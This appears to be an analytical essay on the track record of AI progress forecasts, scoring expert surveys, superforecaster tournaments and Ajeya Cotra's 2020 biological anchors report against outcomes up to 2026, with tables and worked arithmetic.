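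Alexander's list of completed tasks differs from Levermore's final list only on writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. Levermore counted it as not met, while Alexander dated it to 2023, exactly the researchers' median, and was amazed by their accuracy. But counting the essay as met would worsen the survey's score in Levermore's analysis from 0.21 to 0.24, almost as bad as answering 50% to everything. The researchers' median was seven years, so the rounding rule assigns only a 10% chance to the essay being met within 5.5 years.

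The 2023 date for the essay also depends on how one combines the answers. Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' curves and reported 2026. The researchers who gave probabilities put the chance of AI reaching this milestone within ten years at only 25%. Only 42 of the 352 experts saw the essay question, and only some of those gave dates, although Alexander's account suggests that all 352 agreed on 2023. The StarCraft question had a total sample of 24 people.

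### The record after ten years

The survey closed in June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts ran to June 2026. By then AI had made far more progress in mathematics than the researchers had expected. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers. In the same month OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

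The table gives the median answers of the researchers who were asked for dates, with part-years rounded down. The verdicts on robots and games are from 2023. Robots have improved since then, so a task marked "not met by 2023" may be possible now.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Outcome | Judged by | Against the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | Met in 2019 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
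| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Met in 2021 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
| Write simple Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | Met in 2021 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
| Look up simple facts better than an expert | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Met in 2022 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Met in 2022 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
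| Explain a game program's moves | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Met in 2022 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | Met in 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Inside |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Met by September 2026 | Inferred from Todd, 2026 | Early |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Met by October 2026 | Inferred from Todd, 2026 | Just early |
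| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Late unless met by mid-2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Late unless met by mid-2026 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Not late before 2031 |
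| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Not late before 2036 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 | Not met by 2023 | Alexander, 2023 | Not late before 2066 |

The Putnam is an undergraduate contest whose questions have known answers, so a system that scores 94% on FrontierMath can presumably match its best entrants. It is less clear whether AI has met the theorem-proving milestone, because the task included choosing which theorems to prove, and people had posed many of the problems that AI solved. But the survey asked only what a laboratory could do within a year if it tried, and AI had probably met that standard for theorems too. Because a task becomes feasible up to a year before anyone completes it, the date when this one became feasible falls slightly before the 10% point of mid-2026.

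Of all 32 tasks, 11 came inside the range by 2023, two came early and one is late. Another four had 90% dates in mid-2026: StarCraft, laundry, telephone banking, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. If AI could do none of these four by then, five tasks are late. None of the remaining 14 can be late yet.

If the ranges were calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks should come before the 10% date and about three after the 90% date, so the number of misses so far is unremarkable. But the misses were large. AI reached the Putnam standard 25 years before the median date and the theorem standard 40 years before it.

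The median ten-year probabilities add up to 13 tasks by 2026, while the answers of the researchers who gave dates imply about 18, if we again draw straight lines between the points. By October 2026 AI had managed at least 13, and that count assumes it had managed no new ones outside mathematics since 2023, which seems unlikely. The true number may well be between 13 and 18, in which case the half of the panel that gave probabilities was too cautious and the half that gave dates was too optimistic.

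### Mathematics and text, robots and games

The totals don't show the large differences between fields. The next table adds up the ten-year probabilities within each group of tasks and compares them with what AI had done.

| Group | Tasks | Expected by mid-2026 | Met by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 0 (both met by October 2026) |
| Text and code | 10 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Images, speech, music and other tasks | 10 | 4.2 | 3 |
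| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.4 | 0 |

In text and code, AI reached nearly twice as many milestones in seven years as the researchers had expected in ten. In games, it reached only the poker milestone. The researchers gave each of the two mathematical tasks, proving publishable theorems and doing well in a contest, a 5% chance of being achieved by 2026. The chance of both was therefore at most 1 in 20. It would have been 1 in 400 if the tasks were independent, but a program that could prove publishable theorems would also do well in a contest.

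The same general-purpose language models improved at mathematics, text and code. The researchers had forecast each task separately, and readers could not tell from a list of medians that seven or eight of the tasks might be achieved together.

Some of the shortfall in games probably comes from lack of effort. DeepMind's StarCraft program ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019 but did not consistently beat the very best. Few people would have cared enough about Angry Birds to train a large model to play it. If a well-funded laboratory could have won at Angry Birds by 2022, the researchers' forecast was right and the scoring is wrong. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the robots, because a machine that could fold clothes as fast as shop staff would have had obvious buyers.

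### The same questions in 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical between rounds. Only about 6% of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. Alexander scored nine tasks as done, and the new panel's median date was too late for all nine.

| Task | Year done | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
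| Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Grouping images | 2021 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Sorting very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explaining a game program's moves | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

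AI did eight of the nine tasks before the date by which the panel gave it a 10% chance of success. It had already done the first three when the survey went out. A poker program had beaten leading professionals three years earlier, but the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something a machine could already do, and so read the question as asking for more. To allow for this, Alexander looked at five other tasks, which he judged that ChatGPT met when it came out about three months after the survey. These were not trick questions, and the right answer was "almost immediately", but the median answers were four, five, five, nine and ten years. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did. Angry Birds was again the task the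 panel expected AI to master first.

His tally of nine early and none late still makes the panel look worse than it was. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late in 2023. The 10% dates are a better test. If the panel was well calibrated, about 10% of tasks should be done before those dates over the long run, but eight of 32 (25%) already were. Without the three that AI had done beforehand, it is at least five of 29 (17%). That is still too many, but most of them came from a single product, so they should count as little more than one surprise.

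His tables are also inconsistent. The first table dates video reconstruction to 2021 and speech transcription to 2022, but the second lists both as not yet done. Counting them would make the panel's record worse.

In mathematics, however, the 2022 panel's forecasts were far more accurate than the 2016 panel's. The median date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027, which was very close. The median date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, which was still about a decade too late.

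### A standard distance

The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence than the 2016 panel but did worse on many tasks. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years to convey an attitude instead of working out a date. They might answer "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but good people are making progress on it, whatever year they are asked. That answer puts the date at 2022 for people asked in 2016 and at 2028 for people asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents look prescient and the 2022 respondents look foolish, although both reasoned in the same way.

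The extreme version, which he calls Platt's law, holds that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. He named it after Charles Platt, whose complaint about AI enthusiasts had prompted Vinge to give fixed dates.

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, the expected result if forecasters had a fixed date in mind, and six years, the expected result if they had a fixed number of years from the present in mind. The mean shift was only about one year later, because the predicted dates for three tasks (theorems, the Putnam and the bestselling novel) moved 29, 24 and 14 years earlier.

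According to Todd, a later survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median forecast was about 2054, 30 years away. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems less than two years after the survey.

But other dates have moved in ways that a fixed distance can't explain. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey, found that respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 panel had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when a fixed distance would have moved it one year later. People evidently respond to news, at least when it is as big as ChatGPT.

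It can also be reasonable for a forecast to stay the same number of years away as time passes. Suppose a task needs one breakthrough that has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then about ten years. If six years pass without it, a careful forecaster will still give a median of about ten years. The tasks that remain undone have also turned out to be harder than the average task on the list, which is a good reason to push their dates back.

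Neither argument justifies a forecast of 2027 for something that happened in 2019. For those tasks, respondents most likely didn't know what AI could already do. A computer vision specialist, for example, might well not follow poker programs. The 2022 results are therefore at least as clear a sign of inattention as of a habit of giving round numbers.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2023 survey's forecasts put the chance of AI reaching several milestones by 2028 at 50% or more, including building a payment-processing website without help. Five years is about what Alexander's theory predicts for a task of medium difficulty, but it may also have been a sensible estimate. In AI Impacts' account of the method, Grace, who leads the surveys, advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

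### Superforecasters and later panels

If researchers forecast badly because they rarely practise, people with a proven record might do better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar things had happened, but the improvement was 0.88 points for AI questions, compared with 1.25 for all questions. Forecasting skill therefore seemed to help less with AI, though the AI questions may have been harder.

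The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made between June and October 2022 on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had done about equally well overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. They usually start from how often things have changed in the past, which works well for elections and wars but poorly when a trend is speeding up. The timing also made forecasting difficult, because the tournament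 closed just before ChatGPT came out.

Forecasts made at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 did better. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's answers to a survey about the year ahead. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest, a newsletter and website. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the typical AI researcher did.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
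|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
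| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The starting values for the first, second and fifth rows include OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.)

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, and two of the other three were too low. Some respondents doubted that companies would publish high cybersecurity scores, for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave a starting figure from August 2024, and by December the true rate was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew 4.8 times, and even tripling the December rate would have given only $19 billion.

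Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had a Brier score of 0.26. People who expected HLMI before 2030 did no better on the survey as a whole than those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose long-range dates to trust.

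Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had again expected the least progress. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, as things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

He included his own forecasts, most of them made in August 2025 for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They were higher than most, yet the two that missed both missed badly:

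| Test | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |

Todd traces his errors to early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also given only a 7% chance of AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, because he thought a system might do well on hard problems with known answers but still lack the insight to find new answers.

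Todd was writing two months before many of these forecasts came due, when it was easy to see which ones AI had already beaten but too early to tell which would prove too high. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. This bias toward noticing forecasts that were too low can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

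In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the public said 2037, so the superforecasters no longer gave later dates than the experts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about two years, is the best-known forecast to have erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd,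 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

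## Probability distributions over compute: the 2020 biological anchors report

The fullest successor to the forecasts of Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Earlier forecasters had mostly asked when a computer would be fast enough to run something like a brain. Cotra instead estimated the compute needed to train such a system, as a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, and calculated the chance that someone could afford that much by each year. Her median date was 2052. By 2026 that looked about twenty years too late, and the largest single error was in a growth rate that she had given little attention.

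Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts "transformative AI". In a 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander describes this as AI that brings about a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution, which would probably require it to be about as smart as people. Cotra warned that the report might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

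### From running a brain to training a model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew on Carlsmith's work to take 10^15 FLOP/s as a central estimate for the brain. The AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain, so she allowed ten times as much for a transformative model, or 10^16 operations per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to do what a person does in one second. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that for a language model this is the time it takes to process three or four words, since people read that many in a second.

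Cotra then estimated the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a model would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to keep up with human speech and reactions, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30. A model running at 10^16 operations per second would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

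Larger models need more training data, so the number of parameters also affects the length of training:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model, so K × P^α is the number of learning episodes. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each episode. H is very short for a model trained to predict the next word, because each prediction can be checked immediately, but much longer for a model trained to run a company, because it might take years to tell whether a decision was good.

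Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. All else equal, a one-year horizon requires about 32 million times as much training compute as a one-second horizon.

Cotra saw reasons for both short and long horizons. A model trained to handle customer service calls would do much of its learning on how to produce sensible English, for which the horizon is closer to a single word than to a whole call. She thought models trained in this way could automate more than 5% of economically valuable human work or make it much more efficient. However, a transformative model might also need abilities that natural selection had shaped over generations lasting many years, and training might have to include similarly slow feedback.

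### Six anchors and one distribution

Cotra treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate anchors, or starting points for an estimate. Their medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, and Cotra gave the three anchors a combined 65% of the weight.

The other three anchors use different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 30 years). The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the computing done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, more than 10^40 operations, almost all of them in nematode worms.

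Epoch AI explains that the six anchors together received 90% of the probability, and the other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were far too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

To turn this distribution into dates, Cotra forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on a training run, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. Together these give the effective compute that someone could afford in each year, and then

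chance by year t = share of the distribution at or below the effective compute affordable in year t

If developers can afford 10^30 operations in some year and a quarter of the distribution lies below 10^30, the chance of transformative AI by that year is 25%.

Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Unlike Bostrom's 1997 forecast, which gave dates without stating how likely he thought they were, her report gave a probability for any year. But the probabilities came almost entirely from uncertainty about how much compute would be needed to train transformative AI, because the report used a single curve for the effective compute that developers could afford.

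### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's report repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People know how differently brains and chips use energy, so they can see that comparing their energy use is useless for this purpose. They know much less about how each uses computation, and Yudkowsky thought comparing their computation seemed reasonable only because of this ignorance.

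Yudkowsky also argued that such estimates are likely to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute than the best one known today. In his example from about 2006, someone estimates the compute needed for AI by adding up all the computation that evolution used. Researchers later made progress with gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments and needs far less compute than repeating evolution. Yudkowsky expected Cotra's estimate to prove too high for the same reason, and he didn't think that combining several such estimates, each with a wide range, would help.

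In Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that the model already assumes better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a task every two to three years. By Yudkowsky's calculation, this rate implied that researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power, which he evidently thought was impossible. He suspected that this adjustable number had allowed the report to arrive at a date 30 years away, in line with Platt's law.

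Yudkowsky used the AlphaGo example to argue against the whole method, but it could also mean that the report assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they become about 59,000 times as efficient in ten years.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how people would develop transformative AI and how closely the compute estimates determine an overall view of the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful for setting bounds.

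The forecast has held up as a late bound, because faster progress strengthens the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century. The early bound has done less well, because the report gave only a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, which many people now consider likely.

### The slow growth rate

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own dates earlier, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought that training on short horizons might be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected.

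Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson determined the training requirement by the same method as Cotra. Including the possible speedup moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's date now looked so late. The table gives growth as a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means 30% a year.

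| What grows | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Computing used for the largest training runs | About 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective compute (the product) | About 2.4 | 10.7 |

Alexander gives the assumed total growth as 3.6 times a year, but this seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is the measured growth of computing before any gain from algorithms. The factors he lists for Cotra multiply to about 2.4, and Crox gave about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. The lower figure also fits Cotra's median. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and Alexander puts the goal twelve orders of magnitude higher. Starting from 2020, growth of 2.4 times a year would reach that goal in 2052, while growth of 3.6 times a year would reach it in 2042.

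Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computing each of six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, and over the period the requirement halved about every 16 months.

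She then assumed slower progress than this, because the study covered one narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve. No transformative model existed yet, so researchers could not work on its efficiency as directly. Training one might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but she should have adjusted toward faster progress instead.

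| Source of the rate | Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown, on AlexNet's task | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Measured for leading AI models | 7.6 months | 3.0 |

If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 24 years instead of 32, so her adjustment explains less than half of the 20-year error. The bigger problem was that their study measured the wrong kind of task. Matching a 2012 network was easy by the standards of the leading models, and later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where the simplest improvements have already been made, and hard ones.

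On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap between 2.4 and 10.7. The rest comes from computing, partly because Cotra and Davidson left out the growing length of training runs. Alexander writes that correcting the estimate for algorithms alone would have brought the forecast very close. By the same arithmetic, that correction would have moved the date from 2052 to 2036, and correcting both estimates would have moved it to 2032.

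### Errors in the requirement and errors in the growth rate

Orders of magnitude convert into years here as they do for hardware, with yearly growth in place of the doubling time:

years = orders of magnitude still to cover ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

An error in the compute requirement adds or removes a fixed number of years, while an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. The table shows when effective compute would reach various levels above GPT-3's.

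| Orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 | 2.4 times a year | 5.5 times a year (only algorithms corrected) | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2046 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 12 | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 14 | 2057 | 2039 | 2034 |

A 100-fold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and by only two at the fastest. Going from the slowest growth to the fastest moves the date in the middle row by 20 years.

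Alexander concluded that the choice of anchors had mattered little, which is true of the median forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. But the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 18 years at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, nearly as much as the error in the growth rate. The choice mattered little because Cotra averaged the anchors, and a forecaster who had chosen only one could have been far off.

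Crox's own results also depend on the compute requirement. In Davidson's model, faster growth in effective compute moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, based on an estimate that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's assumptions about how much more compute it takes to automate the rest. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. The date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios Crox then worked out, which gave 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035.

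The faster growth rates alone therefore don't explain the 2030 date, although Alexander's account suggests they do. The lower requirement is also more debatable. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, and an estimate of 1% or 10% would have given a different requirement. But his estimate is based on what AI systems can do, so it avoids the comparison with a brain.

Alexander also compared Cotra's horizons with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. He thought the shortest anchor was ruled out because systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon measures how long a model runs in training before it gets feedback, not the length of the tasks it can complete once trained. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, and some can now complete tasks lasting hours, so training on short horizons seems to produce more capable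 models than the comparison implies. This favours the lower end of Cotra's range.

### Growth rates without a distribution

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, made the most useful criticism of how Cotra handled uncertainty. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hobbhahn called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving time of computing prices and the efficiency of algorithms, where he thought it should have used distributions that change over time. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

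A simplified example shows how much uncertainty about growth in compute can change a forecast. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 22 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. If effective compute is certain to grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, there is a 13% chance of reaching the requirement by 2032, and the median is 2052. If the forecaster keeps the same distribution over the requirement but gives a 75% chance to growth by a factor of 2.4 and a 25% chance to growth by a factor of 10.7, the chance by 2032 rises to 23% and the median moves to 2043.

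Cotra's forecast ran for 80 years, and its estimate of algorithmic progress rested on seven years of data from one task. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated trend would therefore be the largest source of forecast error. A distribution for the growth rate would also have included slower growth, which would have raised the chance of very late dates.

Cotra gave readers tools for trying other values, and some critics identified the report's weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing, which turned out not to be the problem. But Nostalgebraist also noticed that little evidence supported her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* likewise noted that Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute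 distribution and relatively little on the three growth forecasts.

### Did the method fail?

Alexander thought the post-mortem was mostly good news for forecasting. Cotra had rightly expected computing to drive progress, and correcting two of her growth rates gave a date that seemed reasonable six years later. He acknowledged that the average of the anchors might have been sensible only by luck.

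Some readers replied in 2026 that the method itself had failed. They argued that averaging several estimates works when each comes from a sound method with some random error, but only hides the problem when the estimates have nothing to do with how people build AI. They thought that including the computing done by nematodes should have made everyone doubt the other anchors too. It didn't reassure them that the extremes cancelled out, because an estimate can fall between two absurd ones and still be wrong.

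They also disagreed with Alexander about whether AI had changed in a way the model could not represent. Around 2024, developers began to improve results by letting models use much more compute while working on an answer. One critic saw this as the sort of new approach Yudkowsky had expected, and pointed out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that the extra compute soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits the gain. Alexander thought the change was real but too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude.

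Another suspicion was that Cotra might have adjusted other numbers if assuming faster algorithmic progress had given a startlingly early date. Alexander doubted this, because Cotra had used almost the only suitable study. But her 2022 revision brought the date forward through several other changes, so the model left room for judgement. This doesn't show that the original date was biased, and there may be no way to find out whether it was.

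David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, made a more specific criticism of the starting point. Cotra had compared human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and estimated that AI designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. The distribution she then used, however, was centred only one order of magnitude above the brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they hardly measured how good algorithms were in 2020.

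The year whose algorithms the compute estimate describes matters more if algorithms improve quickly, because the forecast counts their progress from 2020. If the estimate described the algorithms of 2010, Cotra left out ten years of progress. That progress would reduce the compute required by about one order of magnitude if algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, and by nearly five orders of magnitude if they improved by a factor of 3.0.

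It is also unclear how far efficiency gains carry over from one task or model size to another. Crox noted that some improvements may not help the next generation of models, which would make 3.0 too high, while others work better in large models than in small ones, which would make it too low. No one has yet created transformative AI as defined in Cotra's forecast, so the compute requirement remains untested.

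Five years of algorithmic progress at 3.0 times a year would make Grok 4's 2025 training run equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, it will reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2027 and the long-horizon median of 10^38 in about 2034. But Crox expected financial limits on this growth to become serious around 2030. If growth then fell to the 2.4 times a year that Cotra had assumed, the long-horizon date would be delayed to about 2040.
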